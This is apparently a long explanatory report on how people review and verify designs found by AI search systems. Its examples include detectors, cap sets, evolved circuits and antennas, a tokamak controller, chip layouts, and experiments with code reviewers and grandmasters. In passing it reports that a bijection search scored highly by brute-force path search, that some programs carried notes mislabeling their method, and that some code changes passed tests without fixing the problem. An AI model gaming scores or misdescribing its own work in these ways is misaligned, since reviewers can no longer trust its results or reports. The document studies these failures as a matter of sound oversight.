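In the general-use design, light circulates in an extra three-kilometre ring between the main interferometer and the light detector before it leaves. According to Quanta Magazine, Adhikari's team realised that the ring probably relied on ideas for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier. Nobody had tried those ideas in an experiment.

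Krenn and colleagues identify the scheme as a form of variational readout. Laser light fluctuates slightly and randomly in strength and phase, and the gravitational-wave signal appears in the phase. But the fluctuations in strength also move the mirrors, which disturbs the phase. Suppose the strength fluctuates by 2 units, the phase by 1, and the signal is 4. If the mirrors turn each unit of strength fluctuation into −3 units of phase, a detector that measures only phase gets 1 − 6 + 4 = −1. A detector that also adds three times the strength fluctuation cancels the disturbance from the mirrors and gets −1 + 6 = 5, which is the signal plus the original phase fluctuation.

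The right multiple depends on frequency, because slow pushes move a heavy mirror further than fast ones. The detector therefore has to combine strength and phase differently at each frequency, and the long ring does this.

If this explanation is right, fluctuations in strength should barely affect the final measurement. The researchers tested this by sending a weak laser beam into the simulated detector and varying its strength and phase. The changes in strength had very little effect on the output at any frequency. They also found that the design adds a new variation to the original theory. A small part of the light in the ring returns to the interferometer, which makes the detector 1.4 times as sensitive at 30 Hz as it would be with a sealed ring.

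*Generative Optical Design*, a web page by the project's collaborators at Caltech Experimental Gravity, instead attributes the same design's improvement to an internal arrangement that cancels part of the arms' dispersion (the way their effect on light varies with frequency). The two explanations may describe overlapping effects, but only the paper reports a test of its explanation. A reader could misunderstand why the design works, even though it is one of the best studied.

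### What nobody has tested yet

All the evidence for these detectors comes from simulation. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that LIGO would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had known about these ideas. This is much less than the gains in the table, which apply to particular frequencies and leave out some sources of noise. It would still be valuable, because a detector that can detect sources 10 to 15% farther away covers about 33 to 52% more space.

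The main scores included quantum noise and laser noise, but not thermal noise from the random motion of warm mirror coatings. When Krenn and colleagues calculated thermal noise for their simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short light paths between mirrors. Because they could identify the mirrors responsible, they knew to raise the minimum path length, which they changed from 10 centimetres to 5 metres before optimizing the designs again. A longer path allows a wider beam, which averages out the motion over more of the mirror's surface. The general-use design still needs better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

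The paper explains only three of its designs in detail. Its main count is 50 designs, but the totals for the four groups add up to 59. The researchers published the whole collection so that others could study it. *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, published by the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light in 2025, described many of the tricks in the designs as still "completely alien" to the team.

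One of Krenn's smaller designs came from a search by his student Soren Arlt for ways to entangle two photons that had never interacted. The design looked nothing like the standard method from 1993, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong. His group traced the trick to a separate field, multiphoton interference, and confirmed mathematically that the design should work. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University built it and found that it worked.

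### A symmetry in FunSearch's code

An explanation can also be useful because it leads to a better result. FunSearch found the 512-point cap set, and researchers also used it to study how quickly the largest cap sets grow as the number of dimensions increases. In the long run, each extra dimension multiplies their size by about a constant, C. The best known lower bound on C had been 2.2180.

One way to raise the limit is to find an admissible set, a list of digit strings that describes how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found a complete one with 792 strings, which raised the limit to 2.2184. Each string has 12 digits, seven of them non-zero, and no two strings have their non-zero digits in the same seven positions.

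Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the program and noticed that it treated positions 0, 4 and 8 (numbered from 0 to 11) together, and did the same with three other groups of three. They checked the strings in the set and found a symmetry. Rotating the three digits in any one group, for example from 1, 2, 0 to 0, 1, 2, and leaving the other digits unchanged gives another string in the set. Each of the four groups has three rotations, so a single string can produce up to 81 strings.

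A search that considers only symmetric sets has far fewer choices to make, so it can handle much longer strings. The researchers ran FunSearch again with this restriction. It found a complete set of 3,003 strings with 15 digits each, which raised the limit to about 2.2195. It then found an incomplete set of 237,984 strings with 24 digits each, which raised the limit to 2.2202. About four-fifths of the total improvement came after people had read the code.

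The small improvement from 2.2180 to 2.2202 compounds with each dimension. In 100 dimensions, 2.2202^100 is about 10% larger than 2.2180^100. C could still be much higher, since the best known upper bound is 2.756.

The new limit holds whether or not the symmetry is the real reason the first set was so good. The evaluator checked the larger sets directly, so a mistaken explanation would have wasted computing time without producing a false result. Trying out explanations in mathematics therefore carries little risk. Researchers have run a riskier test of the same kind in chess, by teaching grandmasters ideas from the program AlphaZero.

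Reading the code also helped with the 512-point cap set. The program gave each point a priority that depended partly on whether the same digit appeared at equal distances from the two ends. The researchers simplified the program by hand and so got a direct description of the set. The set shares some properties with the Hill cap, the largest possible cap set in six dimensions, with 112 points.

This works less well with the search programs that AlphaEvolve produced for many mathematical problems. Each program started from the best object found so far, and Google DeepMind reports that the final object often came from a series of different programs, with early ones making large gains and later ones fine-tuning. Someone who read only the last program would learn how AlphaEvolve refined the object, but not where its main features came from. The mathematicians who worked with Bäuerle and colleagues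 looked for the idea behind a result in other ways. One let an experiment run longer to see whether simpler solutions would appear, and another studied a whole branch of related programs because it seemed to contain several good ideas.

### The scheduling rule in Google's data centres

Readable code can also help a company decide to use a design. Google's Borg system assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. VentureBeat explains that AlphaEvolve's rule for Borg targets "stranded" resources. Suppose a machine has 32 processor cores and 128 gigabytes of memory, and its jobs use all of the memory but only 20 cores. The other 12 cores are stranded because every new job needs some memory. A better rule would spread jobs so that machines run out of both at about the same time.

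According to another VentureBeat article, AlphaEvolve's evaluator simulated the data centres using records of past workloads. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

Google DeepMind says the rule is simple and lists interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment among its advantages. An engineer can see which quantities such a rule uses, work out where it would put an unusually large job, and trace a bad decision to a particular line. A neural network that made the same decisions would be much harder to check. But Google DeepMind gives no example of a fault that engineers found by reading the rule, so it is unclear how much the readable code improved the review beyond making people more willing to adopt the rule.

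*ResearchEVO* (2026), which presents a rival discovery system, calls the same rule a "black-box" improvement and contrasts it with that system's own "human-interpretable" discoveries. The system's developers have an interest in the comparison, but both descriptions can be partly right. Engineers may understand every line of a scheduling rule and know what it will do with any job, without knowing why it wastes less capacity than a slightly different rule. They know enough to debug the rule, but designing a better one takes some understanding of why it works well.

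### When people and models struggle to judge the explanation

A program can be readable and still be of no use to a mathematician. A bijection pairs each member of one set with exactly one member of another, which proves that the sets are the same size. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 form four groups with an even number of members (counting the empty group) and four with an odd number. One bijection adds 1 to a group that lacks it and removes 1 from a group that has it, so {2, 3} goes with {1, 2, 3}. The same rule works for any longer list of numbers and shows why the totals are equal. A program could instead sort both sets alphabetically and pair first with first, second with second, and so on. This pairing is also complete, but it doesn't explain why the totals are equal.

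Brown, He and colleagues (2025), in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, used OpenEvolve, an open program-search system, to try to find useful bijections (one-to-one matchings between two sets) for three problems about paths on a grid. The search solved the first problem, which had a known answer, after 60 rounds. On the second, its best program produced 13 of the 14 required objects in the test case. The third was an open problem, and one program got a nearly perfect score by searching through paths until it found one with the right property. A mathematician would reject this program at once because it doesn't show how the two sets are related.

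Some of the explanations that came with the programs were helpful. The successful program had more than 600 words of notes, including a sketch of how to reverse the pairing, which could help someone write a proof. But other notes were wrong. In some programs for the second problem, the method was mislabeled as a famous bijection that would have solved the problem.

Brown and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which the search had to invent a family of objects that a given formula counts. A computer could check the numbers, but even people found the candidates hard to judge. Many had long, elaborate definitions that looked promising but turned out to make no sense when someone tried to construct an example.

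Asking a language model to judge the programs didn't solve the problem. The researchers had it score each program for simplicity and insight, but when it scored the same program several times, its scores covered the entire possible range. Programs could rank highest by luck when these scores had a lot of weight, and programs that missed the point survived when the scores had little. The researchers suggest using models only to filter out obvious cheating and having an expert regularly inspect the best candidates.

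Comparing what programs do is a more reliable check. On the first problem, 73 programs with varied code and notes contained only 26 different pairings. A reviewer can run them all on the same inputs and discard the duplicates before reading any explanations.

### Whether a well-tested design needs an explanation

There is a good case for relying on tests alone when they cover everything the design has to do. Understanding why AlphaEvolve's rewritten arithmetic circuit was efficient could not have made its verification any stronger. Similarly, the 48-multiplication scheme for matrices is correct whether or not its coefficients are optimal. *ResearchEVO* objects that no human can explain why they are optimal, but nobody has shown that they are. Engineers can also measure a strange wireless chip without first explaining its layout.

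Requiring an explanation also has drawbacks. Understanding just a few of the gravitational-wave detectors took months, and a rule against using unexplained ideas would exclude most of the collection. Explanations can also be wrong, as some of OpenEvolve's notes were, and a convincing one may lead a reviewer to accept a bad design. A result can be useful long before anyone understands it. The physicist Kyle Cranmer and his collaborators used machine learning to find a formula for the density of clumps of dark matter, the unseen material that makes up most of the universe's matter. Their formula fits the data better than one that people had devised, although Cranmer told Quanta Magazine that it is "lacking the story about how you get there".

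Explanations are useful because a test covers only what somebody thought to include. The detector search didn't penalise thermal noise, and it produced designs with far too much of it. Google's simulator used past workloads, so if future jobs need much more memory, engineers who understand the scheduling rule can anticipate problems before they appear in the measurements. People who understand a design can also build on it, as FunSearch's developers did. In some fields, the explanation is the purpose of the work. A mathematician who already knows that two sets are the same size gains little from a formula for a bijection unless it also shows why they are. Bäuerle and colleagues describe a wider worry that mathematics could shift from a creative, understandable process towards opaque automated search.

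How much explanation a design needs depends on how complete its tests are and what people want to do with it. A circuit that has passed a complete check can go into a chip even if its logic still puzzles everyone. A scheduling rule needs enough explanation for engineers to fix it when something goes wrong, and they can always return to the old rule. A gravitational-wave detector needs much more explanation, because nobody can build dozens of full-size alternatives to see which ones work. LIGO took more than 20 years from the start of construction to its first detection. A few months spent finding out why a design works, and what its simulator leaves out, is a small delay by comparison.

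## Building and measuring physical designs

Circuits, antennas and small chips are cheap enough to build and measure, unlike gravitational-wave detectors. A measurement includes every physical effect, even those a simulator leaves out or gets wrong, so it can expose errors that more simulation would repeat. However, it covers only the device tested, under the conditions of the test, and only the quantities somebody chose to measure.

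### A circuit that used more than its wiring

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran an evolutionary search that tested every candidate circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulator (Thompson, 1996, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*). The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells that a computer can rewire by loading a new string of bits. Thompson used a ten-by-ten corner of the grid, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

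The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or filter them with resistors and capacitors, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

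For each candidate, the evaluator played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order and compared the average output voltages for each tone. Even with this simple score, a circuit that just connected its input to its output got a little credit because of small effects in the measuring equipment. The search got stuck on such circuits until Thompson corrected the score.

After about 4,100 generations of 50 circuits, the best one switched cleanly between the two voltages. To find out which cells it needed, Thompson held the output of one cell after another at 0 or 1 and kept the change if the circuit still worked. By his count, the circuit needs only 32 cells. But some of these cells have no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. The output of one of them isn't connected to anything, yet holding it constant made the circuit work much worse. Thompson suggested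 that such cells affect their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

A reviewer working from the circuit diagram would have removed these cells as useless, and a simulation of the logic alone would have supported that decision. Ablation on the real chip showed that the cells mattered, but the automatic test missed some of the effects. Holding any one of several cells in a corner at a constant value lowered the score too little for the test to detect, although holding all of them constant did noticeable harm. Thompson had to watch an oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch the rare faults.

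The circuit also depended on temperature and on its position on the chip. During the search, the chip's temperature stayed within about 5°C of 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly in that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. At each extreme, the output flickered for one of the two tones. When he loaded the same design into a different corner of the chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another circuit from the final population worked almost perfectly there.

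Thompson expected similar trouble on a second chip of the same type, because no two chips are exactly alike. He proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A circuit that relied on one chip's peculiarities would then score badly during the search, before anyone had to review it. He warned that even this might not be enough, since nobody can test every combination of conditions.

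### An antenna for three small satellites

An antenna is easier to predict than Thompson's circuit because its behaviour can be calculated from its shape using well-understood equations. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an antenna in simulation for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission, which sent three 25-kilogram satellites to study the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Each candidate was a list of instructions for adding a piece of wire or turning by some angle. The evaluator calculated how strong the antenna's signal would be in each direction.

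The first design built had four identical arms and met the mission's requirements. While it was in flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, and the satellites also needed a signal in directions close to the antenna's axis. A symmetrical four-armed antenna sends almost nothing that way, so the design no longer met the requirements. The team changed the search to antennas with a single arm. They also ruled out branches, because branched antennas had proved hard to build precisely enough, a problem they could not have found in simulation. Within a month they had a new prototype, a short wire that seemed to bend at random.

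Over the most important angles, the mission specification required a signal at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions. The score used in the search set a target of about 1.6 times that strength, which left room for differences between the simulated antenna and the real one.

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center then tested the antenna in a chamber whose walls absorb radio waves, and it met the requirements. The mission's managers had also paid a contractor for a conventional antenna, with four wires wound in a spiral, so the team had a proper baseline. Each satellite carries two antennas, and on a mock-up of the satellite Linden and colleagues measured these efficiencies:

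| Antennas on the mock-up | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two conventional | 38% |
| One conventional, one evolved | 80% |
| Two evolved | 93% |

The signal patterns published with these figures come from a different evolved antenna, so the percentages may not describe the one that flew. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) makes the more modest claim that the evolved antennas performed comparably to the contractor's. The evidence is therefore stronger that the evolved antenna was at least about as good as the conventional one than that it was far more efficient. The evolved antenna took about three person-months of work, compared with about five for the conventional one. Three copies of the evolved antenna flew from March to June 2006 and were the first evolved hardware in space.

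### Wireless chips with unreadable shapes

The chips in 5G phones contain tiny metal structures that guide high-frequency signals. A team at Princeton University explains in *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* that engineers usually start from a familiar arrangement of parts and adjust its dimensions. The team instead uses inverse design, in which an engineer specifies how the structure should affect signals and a search that uses neural networks finds a shape.

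The search can consider far more shapes than any set of templates offers. In related work on antennas, *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, by Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, divides a surface into small pieces so that it can take almost any shape. A grid of 20 by 20 squares, each either metal or empty, would allow about 10^120 patterns, few of which would resemble textbook designs.

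In December 2024 the Princeton team and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology published results for complete wireless chips in *Nature Communications*, with Emir Ali Karahan as first author. Kaushik Sengupta, the Princeton professor who led the work, says in Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'* that the structures "look randomly shaped". The method took hours to produce designs that would have taken people weeks, and the chips the team manufactured performed better than existing ones.

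However, many of the algorithm's other designs did not work, and Sengupta says human designers still have to correct its mistakes. The manufactured chips were therefore a selection, and their results do little to predict how the next design from the search will perform, so each design has to be tested separately.

Measurement suits these chips well because they are meant to process signals in a specified way, which instruments can check directly. But Thompson's circuit is a reason to measure several copies at several temperatures. If a shape relies on very fine details, small manufacturing differences could make one copy work and another fail, and without an explanation of how the shape works, nobody would know which details to watch.

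### The coils that the controller was not supposed to use

The fusion controller that strained its tokamak had passed a test on the real machine. Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained such controllers in a simulator, then ran them unchanged on a tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland (*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, 2022). Hot plasma is unstable and would quickly touch the wall without constant correction. Each controller reads about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages of 19 coils, 10,000 times a second.

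To guard against errors in the simulator, the researchers varied the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance between simulated runs, and added delays and noise like those in the real equipment. If the plasma entered conditions that the simulator was known to model badly, they ended the run with a large penalty. In one test on the real tokamak, the plasma's outline was typically within 0.75 centimetres of its target, and an error of 2 centimetres would have been acceptable.

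When the current in a coil reverses and the controller commands too little voltage, the power supply can get stuck and deliver no current for a while. To address this hardware fault, the researchers added a penalty for currents close to zero, and the controller learned to apply more voltage during a reversal.

But nobody had written down that some coils should not be used to hold the plasma. Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders, says on the podcast TalkRL that the physicists in Lausanne would never have used them this way because they knew what it would do to the machine. The controller's designers didn't know this, but their training method already enforced operating limits, such as a maximum coil current, so they could easily have added another if someone had told them.

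The test on the real tokamak could not reveal the problem by itself, because the score did not include the strain and each experiment lasted only a second or two. The physicists were afraid that something would break eventually. People who knew the machine had to identify the problem. The retrained controller managed the plasma without those coils.

Degrave and colleagues recommend specifying as little as possible in the score, to give the search the most freedom. For example, when they asked only for a steady position and current, the controller produced a rounder plasma, which removed an instability that it would otherwise have had to counteract. But reviewers then have to check every requirement left out of the score.

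A reviewer can look for such requirements by going through the parts a design uses and asking what each is for. In Lausanne, a table of how heavily the old and new controllers used each coil would probably have made the unusual coils stand out. It also helps to list what nobody measured, such as force, heat and wear, and to ask the people who operate or repair the machine rather than those who built the search.

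### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

Before software can place the millions of small logic cells on a chip, designers have to position its large blocks, most of which hold memory. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that reinforcement learning could do this in under six hours, matching or beating human experts on all key measures. The method, which Google later named AlphaChip, places the blocks one by one on a grid. Completing the wiring for every candidate layout would take too long, so the evaluator uses a "proxy cost", which combines estimates of wire length and of how crowded the cells and wires will be.

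Criticism began inside Google, where researchers claimed in a study that simulated annealing did better when properly implemented. This much older method makes random changes to a layout, accepting some bad ones at first and fewer as it goes on. Google declined to publish the study after an internal committee decided that the experiments did not support the conclusions. Igor Markov, who co-wrote it, later published a critique in which he accused the *Nature* team of cherry-picking, misreporting and probably letting test data leak into training.

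Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, deny all of this and say that Markov offers no evidence. They add that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing design software. They also have an interest in the outcome, because they helped develop AlphaChip. *Nature* investigated the AlphaChip paper and reviewed it a second time. It told the researchers that little needed correcting, and published an addendum in September 2024.

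The most detailed outside test comes from Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego. The group's first attempt, in 2023, cast doubt on AlphaChip's advantage, but Goldie and colleagues raised serious objections. The group had not pre-trained AlphaChip on other chips, which is how the method learns from experience. On one public test chip, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without pre-training to approach the results it could reach in six hours with pre-training. The group also used 26 processes to collect training experience instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16. It stopped some training runs early, and its test chips used older manufacturing technology than Google's.

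Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) answer most of these points in a version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* that is current to November 2025. They used the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, 256 processes to collect training data and twice the suggested amount of training, and they added test chips with 7-nanometre technology. They kept to 8 GPUs because Google's documents indicated that this was enough. On a public example from Google, their runs got a better proxy cost than Google's reference result, which suggests that they ran the method correctly.

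They also completed the wiring of most of the layouts with commercial software and measured the results. These figures are for BlackParrot, a large processor design, in 45-nanometre technology. Lower is better in every column, and "lateness" is the total time by which signals miss their deadlines.

| Layout by | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Lateness (nanoseconds) | Computing (CPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
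| AlphaChip, no pre-training | 1.057 | 47.8 | 1,203 | 19,068 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained by Google | 0.970 | 33.2 | 1,487 | 21,507 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 3,013 | 896 |
| RePlAce, an academic program | 1.151 | 26.9 | 868 | 0.3 |
| Commercial software | 1.024 | 23.1 | 356 | 2.6 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 322 | – |

Pre-training shortened AlphaChip's wires by about 31%, which supports Google's point about pre-training. But the human expert's layout had even shorter wires and far less lateness, despite having the worst proxy cost. Simulated annealing had the best proxy cost and the most lateness. The proxy cost didn't match these results partly because it penalises crowded wiring even when the wires fit. On the large designs, the software could complete the experts' layouts with at most slightly more rule violations than AlphaChip's.

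This weakens some of the critics' evidence as well as Google's. Annealing had a lower proxy cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of nine test cases and shorter wires in seven, but AlphaChip had less lateness in six. Neither method clearly produces better chips, although annealing needs much less computing. The comparison with people is more damaging to the 2021 claim, because on the larger designs experts did better than AlphaChip on the final measures in five of six cases.

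Goldie and colleagues reply that the method has worked in production. Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of its AI chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after, and the Taiwanese company MediaTek says it has adapted the method for its own chips. Even when AlphaChip was outperforming human experts on the measurements, its developers had to work for a long time before Google's chip team trusted it enough to use its layouts.

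These chips are good evidence that the layouts work, but weaker evidence that AlphaChip is better than the alternatives. Each chip contains only one layout of each block, and nobody manufactures a second version with the expert's layout to see which runs faster. The layouts have to be compared in design software, and only Google can do this for its own chips.

Outsiders could not check several other things:

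- Google has not released the blocks from its AI chips that it used for pre-training and for the main results in *Nature*. When Kahng's group pre-trained AlphaChip on variants of a public design, it did worse than Google's pre-trained version.
- Google supplies the programs that calculate the proxy cost and position groups of small cells only in compiled form, so Kahng's group had to work out what they do and rewrite them.
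- In a blind internal comparison in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Google says that the software licences forbid it to publish such comparisons.
- Critics suspected that AlphaChip benefited from a rough layout that commercial software had produced beforehand. Google removed this information for one block and found almost no difference, but outsiders can't repeat the test on that block.

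Confidentiality has limited the critics too. Kahng's group could publish its results for one 12-nanometre technology only as ratios, to protect the manufacturer's secrets. Goldie and colleagues also complain that the group did not share some of the files needed to repeat its first study.

The two sides had not settled the matter by November 2025, when Cheng and colleagues wrote that neither the data nor the code was fully available. In 2026 Dharna and colleagues still listed chip design among the practical successes of reinforcement learning. That is fair if success means producing layouts that a company is willing to manufacture. The stronger claim, that AlphaChip matches or beats experts on every key measure, has not held up on the public test chips. Google could let others test this claim on more suitable designs by releasing a few blocks from a retired chip, along with the layouts that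 its engineers and AlphaChip made for them.

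## Experiments on what human reviewers accept and reject

There is very little direct experimental evidence on whether experts can tell sound machine-found designs from flawed ones. To test this, researchers would first establish which designs work, then give experts a mix of sound and flawed ones, all unlike anything a person would normally propose. If a reviewer accepted 40 of 50 sound designs and 15 of 50 flawed ones, the false rejection rate would be 20% and the false acceptance rate 30%. Both rates matter because a reviewer could avoid rejecting any sound designs by accepting everything, including the flawed ones.

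There may be no published experiment on which machine-discovered algorithms and designs human reviewers accept or reject. In the closest studies, researchers have asked programmers to review ordinary code written by AI, taught chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, recorded when teachers and retail staff corrected or overruled algorithms, and asked experts to rate AI-generated research.

### Software maintainers and AI-written code

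In March 2026 METR published a study of how often maintainers of software projects would accept code written by AI. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems reported in open-source projects. A language model changes a project's code to fix a problem, and tests check whether the change works. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest from late 2025. Without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change, they decided whether they would add it to the project. The tests had passed 265 of the changes.

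METR also included 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of these, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. A model whose changes were approved as often as the human ones would then score 100%. This adjustment reduced the average gap between the models' test pass rates and their approval rates from 34.9 percentage points to 24.2. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for how inconsistent reviewers are.

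The maintainers rejected some changes for faults and others for style. A faulty change doesn't solve the reported problem or breaks something else, so the tests missed an error. A change with poor style may work but be long-winded or ignore the project's conventions. A project has good reason to refuse such code, since people will have to maintain it, but the refusal isn't evidence that the tests were wrong. The 24-point difference includes both kinds of rejection.

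The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes varied from model to model. They approved far more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also found more that passed the tests without doing what they were supposed to do. With Claude 4 Opus, many changes that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on style. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mostly on style, and GPT-5 was much weaker on style than Anthropic's models.

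Small matters of taste probably don't explain most of the difference. The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable, and METR recalculated the results, counting any change rated above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human changes reached roughly that level, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

Nobody checked independently whether the maintainers were right, so the study's results can't be used to calculate rates of false acceptance or false rejection. The hand review of GenProg's repairs was meant to establish which ones were wrong. Each of the 47 human changes had once satisfied somebody in the project, yet the maintainers rejected about a third of them. They may have rejected some because the project's standards had changed, or because they had to work during the study without the automatic checks they normally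 use.

The models also had only one attempt at each problem, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a change after comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what these models can do. The result is even weaker evidence about strange designs, because the problems were routine and the human fixes averaged about 17 lines.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

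The chess study used much less familiar ideas. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, then tested whether four of the world's best players could learn them. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so it never learned human habits.

AlphaZero's neural network converts each position into thousands of numbers to choose a move. Schut and colleagues assumed that an idea, such as gaining space, corresponds to a weighted sum of some of these numbers. They collected positions where one version of AlphaZero disagreed with a clearly stronger version about the best move. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences it had considered. They looked for a weighted sum of a few of the numbers that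 was higher at every step of the preferred sequence than in the worse ones. If three of the numbers were 2, 5 and 1 in the preferred sequence and 4, 3 and 1 in a worse one, the second number alone would be enough to tell them apart.

This produced many candidate ideas, most of them useless for teaching. To filter them, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated an idea, tested it on other positions of the same kind, and discarded 97.6% of the ideas. They then checked whether patterns in human games could describe each remaining idea as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games could, and removed 27.1% of those remaining. The surviving ideas had no names, and the researchers found it hard to describe them without oversimplifying.

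Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the ideas. The researchers then showed them the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally gave them new puzzles based on the same ideas. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
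| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards.

In one of the first puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where an enemy pawn could chase it away, then brought it back to the square where the grandmaster would have put it in the first place. The detour, which looks like a wasted move, draws the pawn forward and weakens the enemy king. Several moves later, AlphaZero can sacrifice its queen and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice would lose the game if the pawn had not advanced. After seeing the full sequence, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

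The gains may not have come from studying AlphaZero's solutions, because the study had no control group of players who tried both sets of puzzles without seeing the solutions in between. The researchers divided the puzzles between the two sets at random, but with only about 12 per player, the second set could easily have been less difficult by chance. Results improved for eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. If improvement and decline had been equally likely, at least eight of those ten changes would have been improvements about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and point out that the players may just have learned to look for strange moves, although players at this level do that routinely.

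That possibility matters for review because every puzzle had a sound solution. Someone who had learned only to prefer odd moves would have scored better in the final test, but would wrongly accept some flawed ideas when reviewing a mix of sound and flawed ones.

The study contains some apparent false rejections. An earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. It reports that in the final test they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose a different one. In one puzzle, a grandmaster rejected AlphaZero's pawn advance because the opponent could reply with a rook move that seemed to protect an extra pawn. AlphaZero had calculated the same reply but evaluated the rook as badly placed there.

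AlphaZero searches for the best move against a perfect opponent and can calculate far more than a person. In a real game, a human player with limited time may reasonably reject its move for a slightly worse one that is easier to follow up. An engineer could similarly prefer a slightly slower algorithm that the team knows how to repair.

### Grades with an AI label

Reviewers may judge the same result differently depending on who they think produced it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI grading system had. The grade was always wrong, because the exercise had either four correct answers and deserved 8 or one correct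 answer and deserved 2.

The exercise came with a list showing which answers were right, so the teachers only had to count them, but many stayed close to the suggested grade. When that grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were off by about 1.4 points on average if the suggestion was labeled as a colleague's and 1.6 if it was labeled as an AI system's. A teacher who left the grade at 5 would have been off by 3 points, so both groups corrected only about half the error. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.3 points, or 22%.

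When the suggested grade was too generous, the average error was 1.9 points if the suggestion was labeled as a colleague's and 1.8 points if it was labeled as an AI's. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the data don't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the main result as teachers being less likely to correct a harsh AI grade. But the experiment measured the size of the remaining error. The average error could also rise if just as many teachers changed the grade but changed it by less.

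Megalokonomou attributes the effect to people seeing strictness as a sign of competence, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. The researchers asked the teachers what they thought of the grader only after the teachers had given their own grades. The paper is also inconsistent. It reports that teachers rated human graders as more capable in both situations, but it explains the harsh grades by saying that the AI label made the grader seem more capable. The effect appeared larger among younger teachers and those confident with technology, though Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these differences are uncertain.

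An AI reviewer's rejection of a discovered design that works is the closest equivalent to a harsh AI grade. The experiment suggests that a person checking such a rejection might defer to it more than to a colleague's. It gives no clear evidence that people are more forgiving of flawed work when an AI system has approved it. Both inferences are tentative because the teachers were doing a familiar task with the answers in front of them, while a reviewer of a strange design may have nothing comparable to count.

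### Overruling a readable algorithm

People can also trust a good algorithm too little. Employees at Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade, decide how many of each product to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compared how these employees used recommendations from two algorithms, one easy to understand and one not.

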